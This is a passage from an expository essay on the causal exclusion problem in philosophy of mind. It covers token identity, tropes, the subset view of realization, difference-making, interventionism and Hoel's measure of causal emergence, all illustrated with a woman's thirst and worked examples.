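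Davidson derived token identity from the principles without any evidence from neuroscience, although they seem to imply that thoughts cannot move bodies. Suppose the woman's decision to drink causes her arm to move. A strict law must cover the two events, and since no strict law is stated in terms of decisions, it must be a physical law. The decision must therefore have a physical description to which the law applies, which makes it a physical event.

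Critics object that the same reasoning deprives mental properties of any effect. If the only strict laws that cover the event mention its physical properties, it apparently moves the arm in virtue of those properties alone, much as the soprano's note breaks the glass. Davidson answered in 1993 that events cause things, but not in virtue of anything, and that people describe those events in mental or physical vocabulary. On his view, asking whether the decision moved the arm as a mental or a physical event is like asking whether it did so as described in English or in German. His reply is consistent, but it depends on his refusal to treat properties as real features of events. Anyone who thinks that a paperweight's mass, and not its colour, explains how deeply it dents soft clay already accepts the distinction he rejects.

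In 1987, Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer tried to find a role for mental properties that Davidson could accept. In the woman's case, they would say that if the event in her brain had not been a decision to drink, her arm would not have reached for the glass. One objection is that this holds only because removing the decision also removes the neural activity. If the event kept all its physical properties but was not a decision, the arm would still move. LePore and Loewer replied that the same test would also deny physical properties a role, because a decision to drink with different physical properties would still have moved the arm. Louise Antony answered that Davidson is not entitled to this claim, because if mental properties place no constraints on what causes what, nothing settles what such a decision would have done.

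### One instance of two types

Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, accepts that properties matter and applies the identity claim to them. He observes that "property" can mean what many things share or what does the causal work in one of them. The roundness that all round apples share is a type. The roundness of one particular apple, which makes it leave a round dent in clay, belongs to that apple alone. Philosophers call such an instance a trope. Robb thinks that tropes do the causal work and that a type is a class of resembling tropes.

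On this view, multiple realizability shows only that mental types are not physical types. The class of thirst tropes might include the woman's and her dog's, and each could be physical even if they resemble each other too loosely to form a single physical type. Robb compares this with red, which covers both the scarlet of a blanket and the crimson of a chair. The neural trope that was supposed to exclude the woman's thirst trope cannot do so, because they are the same trope.

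The objection to Davidson seems to apply here too. If one trope is both mental and physical, perhaps it moves the arm only as something physical. Robb replies that this treats the trope as though it had further properties of its own. An event can have both a painful feel and an electrical charge, so it makes sense to ask which mattered. But a trope of painfulness is itself a feel rather than something that has one, so there are no separate mental and physical sides of it to ask about.

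A harder objection is that this afternoon's thirst could perhaps have persisted through a change in a single neuron, while the exact neural trope could not. If so, there are two tropes, and the exclusion problem arises again. Robb grants that the woman could have been thirsty without that neural trope, but he does not see why her thirst would have been *this very* trope. He adds that tropes are the world's basic building blocks and that basic things should be fully specific. This argument will not persuade someone who doubts that everything with causal powers is basic.

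Robb's solution is coherent, but it gives non-reductive physicalists only half of what they want. Only the type thirst is distinct from everything physical, and the type does not move the arm; a particular thirst does, and that is identical with something physical. Robb accepts this and calls his view an identity theory. The view keeps thirst as a single type, whereas Kim splits it into many, but Robb considers this a slim advantage because Kim's many kinds of thirst might also be grouped by resemblance.

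### Sharing some of the realizer's powers

Around 2000, Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson each proposed that an instance of thirst is distinct from its realizer but shares some of its causal powers. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) uses "power" in an undemanding sense, for whatever a property contributes to what a thing can bring about in given circumstances. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so these properties give it different powers. The circumstances can include the thing's other properties. In Shoemaker's example, being knife-shaped lets an object cut butter if it is made of wood, and cut wood if it is made of steel.

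Wilson's condition is that, on a given occasion, the higher-level property has some but not all of its realizer's powers. Let N be the firing pattern that realizes the woman's thirst, and D the one that realizes her dog's. The real lists of powers would be very long, but a few invented entries show how the lists relate.

| Power | Thirst | N (woman) | D (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. Makes its owner look for water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
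| b. Makes its owner drink on finding water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c. Makes its owner quicker to notice water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| d. Produces a certain trace on an electrode in a human brain | No | Yes | No |
| e. Draws extra blood to a certain region of a human brain | No | Yes | No |
| f. Produces a certain trace on an electrode in a dog's brain | No | No | Yes |

The powers of thirst, {a, b, c}, are a proper subset of the powers of N, {a, b, c, d, e}. Since identical things have the same powers, thirst is not identical with N. But anything with N has all the powers of thirst. As *The Subset View of Realization* explains, if those powers are what make a property thirst, then anything with N must be thirsty. The view therefore explains both why thirst is distinct from N and why it supervenes on N.

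When the woman reaches for the glass, her thirst and N both cause the movement through a single power they share. In a firing squad, by contrast, each bullet has its own power to kill. Karen Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares shared powers to a race whose only winner, Inez García-Johnson, gives both the García family and the Johnson family a winner.

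Shoemaker and Wilson disagree with Kim mainly about inheritance. Under his causal inheritance principle, an instance of thirst has exactly the powers of its realizer. They hold that it has only some of them, so there is no longer a reason to identify the two instances. The woman's thirst and the dog's also have the same short list of powers, so thirst is not the causal mixture Kim claimed it was.

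Wilson includes the feel of thirst in the account, which Kim refused to do. She argues that how a state feels affects what it causes, so the feel is already part of the state's powers.

One difficulty is that a property can have a subset of another property's powers just by being an ingredient of it, as being red is an ingredient of being red and round. If thirst were an ingredient of N in the same way, it would be just another neural property. Wilson suggests that thirst relates to N as red relates to scarlet. You can't get scarlet by adding a separate ingredient to red, the way you get "red and round" by adding roundness.

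Kim objected that the subset view begs the question. The empty set is a subset of every set, so even an epiphenomenalist, who thinks thirst has no causal powers, could agree that the powers of thirst are a subset of N's. Shoemaker and Wilson exclude this possibility by requiring thirst to have at least one power, which the epiphenomenalist denies. Kim is right that the view does not establish mental causation from scratch. But the exclusion argument is an attempt to derive a contradiction from the premise that thirst has effects, so, as Bennett points out, one can answer it just by showing that the contradiction does not follow.

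### Constitution and the two assassins

Derk Pereboom, in *Robust Nonreductive Materialism* (2002), holds that physical states and their powers constitute the woman's thirst and its powers, much as copper constitutes a statue, without being identical with them. His account therefore doesn't rely on shared powers. One argument for non-identity, which Robb resisted, is that the thirst could have survived small changes that its exact neural basis could not.

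Bennett insists that non-reductive physicalists must explain why things in a close relation, such as constitution, never overdetermine their effects, rather than just name the relation and assert that they don't. Her explanation, first published in 2003, uses the test that Kroedel applied to headaches, which is whether the effect would still have happened if either cause had occurred without the other.

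Suppose two assassins shoot a politician at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. If only the first assassin had fired, the politician would still have died, and likewise if only the second had fired. Either assassin could easily have fired alone, so the death passes the test. If each assassin had instead given the politician half of a lethal dose of poison, the corresponding conditionals would both be false. The assassins would then have caused the death jointly, and neither would have been enough alone.

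For thirst, the important conditional is "If the woman had had N without being thirsty, her arm would still have moved." If N includes everything that guarantees thirst, this is only vacuously true, which does not count. But N might be just the firing in one part of her brain. The same firing could occur in tissue with no working connections to the rest of her body. There it would not be thirst, because it would not play the role of thirst. It would not move her arm either, so the conditional is false. Bennett's idea is that the surroundings that make the firing count as thirst also enable it to move the arm.

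These surroundings may not always coincide. Suppose the firing had lost its normal link with lack of water but could still send signals to the arm. A strict functionalist might say that the woman was no longer thirsty, yet her arm could still reach for the glass. To avoid this result, a defender of Bennett's test can include the link with lack of water in N, which makes the "if" clause impossible again. But N then contains more than the cause a physiologist would normally identify.

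In *Exclusion Again*, Bennett (2007) argues that dualists cannot use this defence. They think a special law makes thirst accompany N, and that law could have failed. The woman would then have been physically the same but not thirsty. If physics is causally closed, her arm would still have moved, so the conditional is true in the full sense. Bennett would like to conclude that the exclusion argument defeats dualism but not non-reductive physicalism. She stops short of this because dualists can reject closure.

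Her defence also assumes that thirst is a sufficient cause of the movement. *Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* (2024) proposes instead that a mental cause is necessary for its physical effect but not sufficient. The exclusion principle, which concerns pairs of sufficient causes, would then not apply to thirst and N.

### What does a second property add?

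Even if thirst and N do not compete, a reductionist can ask why anyone should believe in both. Morris's appeal to simplicity is a particular problem for the subset view, because on that view N can do everything thirst can do.

Kim put a version of this objection to Shoemaker as a dilemma. If some of N's powers are irreducibly mental, then N is not purely physical and the view is not physicalism. If all of them are physical, then thirst is a bundle of purely physical powers, and Kim saw no good reason to deny that such a bundle is a physical property. Thirst would not be identical with N, but type identity requires only that it be identical with *some* physical property.

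Wilson proposes that a property belongs to the physical level only if physical laws can operate on it. She argues that thirst does not qualify, because it leaves out details the laws need, such as the quantum spin of particles. Knowing that the woman is thirsty would not let you calculate what her particles will do next. Wilson's answer depends on this criterion, which is reasonable, but Kim could choose a different one, and the difference between their positions is now small. *Causation and non-reductive physicalism*, a thesis from the University of Birmingham, calls relations of this sort "thin non-identity" and warns that they may turn out to be identity on closer inspection. Bennett defends non-reductive physicalism, but suspects that its difference from the reductive kind is not very deep.

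John Heil and Alyssa Ney question whether there is a higher-level property at all. Heil suggests that the word "red" marks a loose similarity among many precise physical properties rather than a further property they share. "Thirsty" could work the same way, and Ney points out that the subset view doesn't rule this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of this kind attribute the usefulness of such words to our limitations. On their view, we would need the word "thirsty" even if physics were complete, because nobody could follow the woman's particles one by one, but our limitations are a poor guide to what exists.

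Wilson concedes Ney's point but denies that she has to rule the alternative out. Thirst appears to be a real property with effects, so she thinks sceptics should give a reason to doubt this, and that the threat of overdetermination no longer provides one. She also doubts that Heil has avoided higher-level properties, since the loose similarities he relies on may themselves be higher-level. Her stated aim is to show emergentists how they can keep their view, not to refute reductionism. This is enough to defend the position against a charge of incoherence, but it will not persuade anyone who gives simplicity a lot of weight.

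O'Connor and Churchill (2010) raise a similar objection in *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism*. They think Kim's argument is basically sound but depends on an assumption he does not acknowledge, that causal powers are real and part of what properties are. If that is right and N already has all the relevant powers, then under physicalism thirst has nothing left to contribute. They examine two accounts of realization that are meant to avoid this result, and argue that neither works. They are unwilling to deny that the mind has effects, so they reject physicalism instead. In their view, mental states emerge from physical states as something new, rather than being realized by them. This is a form of strong emergence.

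Wilson agrees that physicalists cannot give thirst a power that N lacks, but she denies that thirst needs one to be causally autonomous. A distinctive *profile* of powers is enough, and thirst's short list in the table is a different profile from N's. She notes that if her thirst had been realized differently, she would still have reached for her drink. The reaching depends on the powers that thirst has, not on N's power to produce a trace on an electrode.

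O'Connor and Churchill could reply that this only identifies which part of N's work was relevant, and does not give thirst any work of its own. Part of the disagreement is about causation. Wilson's notion of a power is undemanding enough for even followers of David Hume, who think causation is only a matter of regularities, to accept. A subset of N's powers will never be enough if a cause has to supply something that nothing else supplies, but thirst may be a better candidate for the cause than N if a cause only has to match what the effect depends on.

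### Downward causation without new powers

If one of these defences succeeds, the woman's thirst can affect her neurons, but only later, as when it leads her to drink and the neurons then stop firing. Davidson and Robb hold that thirst can do this because it is a physical event or trope, while Shoemaker and Wilson hold that it does so through a power that N also has. In either case, physics alone would still be enough to predict every movement.

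It also does not follow that the woman as a whole acts on her own parts. Wilson specifies that the realizer is a property of a whole configuration, not of any single component. N therefore belongs to a large arrangement of cells, just as thirst does. When thirst and N cause something together, thirst does not act at a larger scale than N.

*New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* accepts this limit and calls the relation "downward determination" to distinguish it from the downward causation of the classical emergentists. In the paper's example, a brick wall's mass affects what happens around it, but all of its causal powers come from the individual bricks and how they combine. Likewise, higher-level properties are supposed to bring about physical changes by constraining how those changes occur, without imposing extra powers from above. The example shows where such powers come from, but not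 how having a certain mass could constrain the bricks.

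## Does it help to treat causes as difference-makers?

On the subset view, thirst does nothing that its realizer does not also do. Some philosophers think this concedes too much to the reductionist. They hold that a cause is whatever makes the difference to its effect, and that by this standard the woman's thirst is often a better candidate than the exact state of her neurons for the cause of her reaching.

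### The pigeon and the red target

Stephen Yablo proposed the idea in his 1992 article *Mental Causation*. In one example, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to *Proportionality* (2021), a Brains Blog post by the philosopher of science James Woodward, Yablo holds that the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet did not. Being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but naming it as the cause wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target. Naming the target's being coloured is too broad, because she does not peck at green targets. Yablo calls a cause proportional when it includes what the effect needed and leaves out what it did not.

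Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Nobody thinks that being scarlet prevents a thing's redness from having effects. Yablo proposed that mental properties are determinables and their realizers are determinates, and Wilson also uses this comparison. If so, the woman's exact firing pattern is a specific way of being thirsty, and it doesn't compete with her thirst as a cause.

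Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes proportionality precise using the notion of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A proportional cause must screen off any more specific candidate that includes it, and no less specific candidate that it includes may screen it off. If the woman had been thirsty without having exactly that firing pattern, she would still have reached for the glass, so her thirst screens off the pattern. If she had merely wanted something or other, without being thirsty, she would probably not have reached for water, so this vaguer state does not screen off her thirst.

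Some philosophers dispute the comparison with colours. A surface cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, and *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the realizers of a mental property need not exclude one another in this way. It also argues that a property can be a determinate of only one determinable, whereas a single brain state might, for example, realize both thirst and tiredness. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) likewise denies that physical properties are determinates of mental ones. These objections damage Yablo's account of realization, but proportionality does not depend on that account, because one can ask whether a cause is too specific for its effect without settling how mental properties relate to physical ones.

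A disproportionate causal claim may still be true. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober describe a quantity Y that depends on another quantity X, where Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, then "X's being 3 caused Y to be 6" is more specific than it needs to be, but it seems true. Woodward agrees. He treats proportionality as a matter of degree, and thinks a claim that leaves out some of the ways the effect depends on the cause is less good but not false.

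This weaker version helps non-reductive physicalists less, because it allows "her firing pattern caused her to reach" to be true, though too detailed. Thirst would be the more informative cause, but the firing pattern would still be a cause as well, so anyone who accepts the exclusion principle would still object.

### Two tests for a cause

Christian List and Peter Menzies wanted a stronger result, and one that did not depend on comparing minds with colours. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), say that the presence of a property F makes a difference to the presence of a property G if and only if two conditionals are true:

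1. If F were present, G would be present. (F □→ G)
2. If F were absent, G would be absent. (¬F □→ ¬G)

The symbol □→ stands for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Such a conditional is true if the "would" clause holds in all the possible situations that make the "if" clause true and otherwise most resemble the actual situation.

List and Menzies depart from David Lewis's standard theory in one respect. For Lewis, no other situation is as close to the actual one as the actual one is to itself, so the first conditional is automatically true whenever F and G are both present. List and Menzies let several slightly different situations count as equally close, so F has to lead to G in all of them for the conditional to be true.

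They illustrate the tests with a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "Taking more than 50 milligrams" fails the first test, because a patient who took 100 would have stayed ill. "Taking exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because a patient who took 200 would also have recovered. "Taking at least 150 milligrams" passes both, so it made the difference.

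Now suppose that three firing patterns, N₁, N₂ and N₃, can each realize the woman's thirst, and that they differ only in the timing of a few spikes. This afternoon she has N₁. Suppose also that she would reach for the glass with any of the three, and would not reach for it if she were not thirsty. Her thirst then passes both tests.

N₁ passes the first test because in nearby situations she is thirsty whenever she has N₁, and she reaches whenever she is thirsty. It fails the second, which requires that she would not reach if N₁ were absent. The smallest change that would remove N₁ is a shift in the timing of some spikes, which would give her N₂ or N₃. She would still be thirsty and reach, so N₁ did not make the difference.

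The reasoning does not depend on the number of realizers. List and Menzies call a causal relation realization-insensitive when the effect still occurs in at least one of the closest situations where the higher-level property has a different realizer. Any such situation is a counterexample to the second conditional for the actual realizer. So whenever a higher-level property makes a difference in a realization-insensitive way, its actual realizer does not make a difference to the same effect. They call this downwards exclusion because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, whereas Kim argued the reverse.

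On this account Kim's principle is false, because N₁ is sufficient for the reaching but her thirst still causes it. List and Menzies also consider a revised principle, that a property and its realizer never both make a difference to the same effect. Whether this revised principle holds depends on the case.

| What the woman would be like without N₁ | Would she reach with N₂ or N₃? | Does thirst make the difference? | Does N₁? |
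|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty, with N₂ or N₃ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thirsty, with N₂ or N₃, in situations as close as any in which she has N₁ | No | No | Yes |
| Thirsty, with N₂ or N₃, in situations less close than those in which she has N₁ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not thirsty at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row would favour the reductionist, since only one of the realizers has the effect and thirst in general is not specific enough to be its cause. List and Menzies conclude, contrary to Kim, that the exclusion principle cannot be true by definition, and that we need evidence to find out which row describes a given case. They therefore do not claim to have proved that minds have effects.

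### Is thirst really insensitive to its realizer?

Their evidence comes from work on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, which Woodward had already brought into the debate. The team recorded from individual neurons in the parietal reach region, where the brain encodes plans to reach for a particular place. A computer program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program worked from average firing rates, and many different sequences of spikes produce the same average. It seems, then, that a monkey could have had the same intention, and reached for the same target, with its neurons firing in a different order.

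The experiment makes insensitivity plausible but does not test it directly. The program's accuracy shows that firing rates carry information about the target, but it does not rule out that the exact sequence of spikes also influences the movement. To test this, someone would have to change the sequence while keeping the rates constant and see whether the monkey still reached for the same fruit.

A reductionist can accept all this but object that an average firing rate is itself a neural property. If the rate is what matters, it passes both tests, and the result shows only that a coarse neural property can be a better cause than a fine-grained one. Kim could identify the monkey's intention with that rate, at least in monkeys. Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, considers a related objection, that the disjunction of all possible physical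 realizers ("N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …") would also pass. He replies that a disjunction of physical properties need not be a physical property, especially when its members have little in common. This is a fair answer for thirst in general, which octopuses as well as people can have, but it does not work for a firing rate in one species, which neuroscientists can measure and which is hardly a list of unrelated properties. Difference-making therefore supports a distinct mental cause only to the extent that multiple realizability does.

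The result also depends on how precisely one describes the effect. Whether the woman reaches for the glass may not depend on the timing of individual spikes, but the exact path of her hand, to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre, probably does. Her thirst is too unspecific to make the difference to that path, whereas N₁, or something nearly as specific, does. The same applies to the effects of thirst on her own brain. Her thirst may make the difference to whether certain neurons stop firing a few minutes later, after she has drunk, but not to exactly when each one stops. If this counts as downward causation, it affects only the broad pattern of neural activity.

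Schlosser (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism, Mental Causation and the Nature of Actions*, uses the distinction between actions and movements to avoid downward causation. A person's arm can rise without the person raising it, for instance if someone else lifts it. On the standard causal theory, a movement counts as an action only if the right beliefs, desires or intentions caused it. The movement of the woman's arm therefore does not guarantee that she reached for anything. This blocks the first stage of Kim's argument, which depends on the assumption that the realizer of a higher-level effect guarantees that effect, whatever happened earlier. Schlosser concludes that mental events can cause actions without causing the bodily movements that realize them. But this gives up the ordinary belief that minds move arms, which Corry relied on.

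### Does downwards exclusion break the causal closure of physics?

If thirst excludes N₁ as a cause, then the arm's movement seems to lack the physical cause that closure requires. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) press this objection in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*. They think Menzies must either accept that closure fails almost every time a mental state has a physical effect, weaken the closure principle, or say that the effects of mental states are usually sensitive to how those states are realized. They find none of these options satisfactory. They also apply Kim's reasoning about beliefs to neurons. Kim had said that if someone would have behaved in the same way without a certain belief, the belief is irrelevant to the behaviour. By the same reasoning, if the woman would have reached for the glass without N₁, then N₁ is irrelevant to her reaching.

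Menzies replies by accepting that every physical effect has a physical condition sufficient for it, given the laws of nature, but denying that every physical effect has a physical difference-maker. N₁ is sufficient for the arm's movement, so a physicist who knew about N₁ and the relevant surroundings could predict the movement without mentioning thirst. Menzies thinks the success of physics supports only the claim about sufficient conditions. In his view, the usual argument for identifying mental events with physical events seems sound only because "cause" changes meaning partway through.

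This is a good defence of the position's consistency. It leaves every particle moving as physics predicts, so it does not turn non-reductive physicalism into strong emergentism. But it is odd to deny that the neural activity in the woman's brain caused her arm to move, and most neuroscientists would refuse to. The denial is less odd given that N₁ is an exact pattern of spikes. Menzies can allow that activity in her motor cortex, described less precisely, made a difference to the movement. However, the more of these coarse physical causes he admits, the more attractive it becomes to identify her thirst with one of them.

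Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, finds a different fault, which the last row of the table illustrates. Scientists randomly draw one of two disks, one crimson and one blue, and show it to Sophie. The disk is crimson, and she pecks. Had it not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore passes both tests, although the exact shade still seems irrelevant. Likewise, suppose that without her run the woman would have had neither N₁ nor any other realizer of thirst. N₁ then passes both tests, so whether it counts as a cause depends on which alternative happened to be most likely.

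Jäger's repair is close to Yablo's original idea. He asks what would have happened if the disk had been red but not crimson, rather than what would have happened without the crimson. Sophie would still have pecked, so the crimson was not required. His account keeps the revised exclusion principle, which List and Menzies reject, but the principle no longer threatens higher-level causes, because it can exclude the lower-level cause instead. Like Menzies, he concludes that some physical effects have higher-level causes and no microphysical ones.

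### Changing thirst by intervention

List and Menzies leave open how to decide which possible situations are closest. Woodward's interventionism, set out in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, ties the question to experiments. Its guiding idea is that one could, in principle, change an effect by manipulating its cause. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not produce a storm, so the barometer is not a cause of the storm.

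An intervention on a variable X with respect to a variable Y is a manipulation that changes X, affects Y only through X, and is statistically independent of any other causes of Y. In Woodward's original definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while every other variable in the set stays fixed.

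Interventionism seems to support non-reductive physicalism, because psychologists can make people thirsty, for example with salty food, and observe that they drink more. Baumgartner names several philosophers who thought the theory showed that mental properties have physical effects even if physics is causally complete. In 2010 he argued that it implies the opposite.

The example has three variables: T, whether the woman is thirsty; N, her neural state; and R, whether she reaches for the glass. For T to be a direct cause of R, it must be possible to change T while N stays fixed. But T supervenes on N, so her thirst cannot change without a change in her neural state. No experimenter could carry out the required manipulation, just as no one could repaint a red wall green without changing its exact shade. Letting N vary does not help, because any manipulation of T then also changes N, and if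 N has its own route to R, the manipulation does not affect R only by way of T. The original definition therefore implies that thirst causes nothing.

The neural state N is not a direct cause of the reaching R either, at least if the reaching is realization-insensitive. If the woman stays thirsty while her neural state changes from N₁ to N₂, she still reaches for the glass, and if she stays free of thirst, she leaves it alone however her neural state varies. The reaching therefore has no direct cause among the three variables. This suggests a problem with the original definition, which was never suited to sets in which one variable fixes another, rather than a fact about minds.

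Woodward's *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) amended the definition to exempt variables related to the supposed cause by supervenience. An experimenter who changes T no longer has to hold N fixed, and the accompanying change in N no longer counts as a separate route to R. Controls are meant to rule out confounders, such as a drug that makes people both thirsty and restless. A realizer is not a confounder of this kind, because thirst could not occur without some realizer. Woodward's *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) adds that requiring realizers to stay fixed would make all upper-level variables causally inert, not only mental ones.

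The amended test gives a clear answer only when different ways of changing the higher-level variable have the same effect. Total cholesterol, for example, includes both low-density and high-density cholesterol. If these affect the heart differently, raising total cholesterol is not a well-defined experiment, because the result depends on which kind goes up. Thirst avoids this problem to the extent that its effects are realization-insensitive, so interventionists need the same empirical assumption as List and Menzies.

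Baumgartner concluded that the amended versions of the theory do not suit the purposes of non-reductive physicalists. Every experiment that changes thirst also changes its realizer. If thirst were a by-product of neural activity and had no effects, as epiphenomenalists believe, salty food would still be followed by drinking, just as it is if thirst is a cause. The amended definition counts thirst as a cause in both cases, so critics can complain that it assumes what non-reductive physicalists set out to show.

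The complaint is justified if the amendment is meant as evidence against epiphenomenalism. It is much weaker if the amendment is meant only to answer the exclusion argument, which, as Bennett pointed out, does not require proving that thirst has effects. Woodward has described a workable notion of cause that leads to no contradiction. The original definition is no more neutral than the amended one, since it rules out every supervening cause before anyone has done an experiment.

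The dispute has since moved to causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams whose arrows encode which variables carry information about which others. In 2017 Alexander Gebharter argued that these nets vindicate Kim. Once you know the woman's complete neural state, learning that she is thirsty adds nothing to your information about whether she will reach, so an arrow from thirst to reaching is redundant. Stern and Eva's *Antireductionist Interventionism* (2020) defends the anti-reductionist position against this challenge. The same reasoning also applies in reverse if reaching is perfectly realization-insensitive, because once you know that she is thirsty, learning which realizer she has adds nothing either.

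In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) set out what they consider the strongest interventionist exclusion argument so far and propose overcoming it with a probabilistic notion of supervenience. If a neural state made thirst only highly probable, thirst could vary while the neural state stayed the same, so an intervention on thirst would be possible in principle. But two physically identical women could then differ in whether they were thirsty, which physicalism, as most philosophers define it, does not allow. Interventionism has not settled the matter in favour of either side. Non-reductive physicalists can either adopt Woodward's exemption and keep strict supervenience, or loosen supervenience so that they don't need the exemption.

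### Dependence and production

Kim's main reply to all these proposals was that they concern the wrong relation. The woman's reaching may *depend* on her thirst, but Kim meant causation in the stricter sense that Corry discusses, in which a cause has to *produce* its effect. As Menzies reports, Kim later suggested that a productive cause is linked to its effect by a continuous chain of intermediate steps, through something like a flow of energy or momentum. In the woman's body, ions cross cell membranes, neurons release chemicals and muscle fibres contract, but thirst supplies no push of its own at any step.

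Reductionists can add that an event depends on many things that did not cause it. In Lewis's example, he writes a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. The losing candidate moves to a distant city, meets her husband at a party there and has children, and generations later one of her descendants dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have been born and so would never have died, but nobody would say that the letter caused the death. List and Menzies answer that the dependence in this case is fragile. If the losing candidate had left the party a little earlier, she would not have met her husband, and the letter would not have led to the death. Their first test rules out such cases because it requires the effect to follow in all the closest situations where the cause occurs. The link between thirst and reaching for water is much less fragile.

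They also doubt that production is clear enough to decide the question. A man who takes contraceptive pills does not become pregnant. Menzies points out that a continuous series of physical processes, perhaps involving transfers of energy, leads from his swallowing the pill to his not being pregnant. Yet the pill is irrelevant, because he would not have become pregnant without it either. So a theory of production needs the idea of difference-making to pick out the causes that matter. Menzies adds that if a cause must by definition transfer a physical quantity, the argument assumes from the start that there are no distinct mental causes.

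Han (2018), in *Mental Causation Is Not Counterfactual*, sides with Kim and argues that production is the better model of how the mental and the physical are related. One of his objections is that counterfactual accounts treat supervenience as if it were causal. This has some force, since the woman's reaching depends on her thirst partly because removing the thirst would also remove the neural activity that realizes it. A reductionist could also require a cause both to produce its effect and to make the difference to it. N₁ would then fail because it is too specific, and thirst as a distinct property would fail because it produces nothing. But thirst might meet both requirements if it is identical with a coarse neural property such as a firing rate. This argument is probably the best use a reductionist can make of proportionality.

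Loewer's doubt about production in fundamental physics applies here too. The laws of physics relate a system's complete state at one time to its states at other times, and do not describe one small event as bringing about another. If that is right, there is only dependence at every level, so Kim cannot contrast production at the fundamental level with mere dependence higher up. Loewer argued in 2007 that an arm movement depends on both a mental event and a neural event, and that both are therefore causes. Menzies objects that the movement does not depend on both events in the way that a bush fire depends on both a lit match and a breeze. The fire would not have started without the breeze, but the woman would still have been thirsty and would still have reached without N₁.

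Kim could reply that production exists among neurons and muscles even if it does not exist among particles. But production would then be a higher-level relation, and he would need a further reason to say that neurons can produce effects but thirst cannot. Reductionists can instead drop the notion of production and say only that the physical state of the world, together with the laws, fixes everything that happens later. Non-reductive physicalists already accept that, and it does not imply that thirst makes no difference.

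## Can the causal strength of different levels be measured?

The tests for difference-making answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the woman's thirst makes the difference to her reaching. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues have tried to measure causal strength. They argue that causal connections can be stronger in a coarse description of a system than in the fine description beneath it, and they call this causal emergence. In Quanta Magazine's *A theory of reality as more than the sum of its parts* (2017), Hoel calls it a way of claiming that a description in terms of agents is "really real".

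Many reductionists attribute the usefulness of coarse descriptions to human limitations. Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, call this the "null hypothesis" of reductionism. It has a mathematical basis, because compression can preserve or lose information but never add any. If Hoel is right, a coarse description can still gain something.

### Effective information

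Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, used a quantity called effective information, which Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns had introduced ten years earlier. It applies to a system that is always in one of n states and moves between them in steps, with fixed probabilities. You set the system to each state equally often, let it take one step, and work out how much the new state reveals about the one you set. The answer is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In symbols:

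EI = H(E) − average of H(E | c)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state, E, when you don't know which state came before. H(E | c) is the uncertainty that remains after you set the system to state c.

As in Woodward's interventionism, setting the states, rather than just watching them, is meant to separate causation from correlation.

Take a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves, and state 4 stays where it is.

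| State you set | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| 3 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Set each state with probability ¼. State 1 then comes next with probability 3 × (¼ × ⅓) = ¼, and so do states 2 and 3. State 4 also comes next with probability ¼. With four equally likely outcomes, H(E) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
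2. If you set state 1, 2 or 3, three equally likely outcomes remain, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If you set state 4, there is none.
3. The average remaining uncertainty is (¾ × 1.585) + (¼ × 0) ≈ 1.189 bits.
4. EI ≈ 2 − 1.189 ≈ 0.81 bits.

States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped into a single state, A, with state 4 relabelled B. Each state then always leads to itself. If A and B are each set with probability ½, the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Knowing which state was set removes all of that uncertainty, so the coarse description has an EI of 1 bit, about 0.19 bits more than the fine one.

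### Why grouping can raise the score

Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, write effective information as a product:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain outcome and 0 if every outcome is completely random. Degeneracy measures how much the outcomes of different states overlap, from 0 if they are spread evenly over all the states to 1 if every state leads to the same outcome. In the four-state system, determinism is about 0.41 and degeneracy is 0, so EI is 2 × 0.41, or about 0.81 bits. Grouping halves the first factor, from 2 to 1, but raises determinism to 1, so EI rises to 1 bit.

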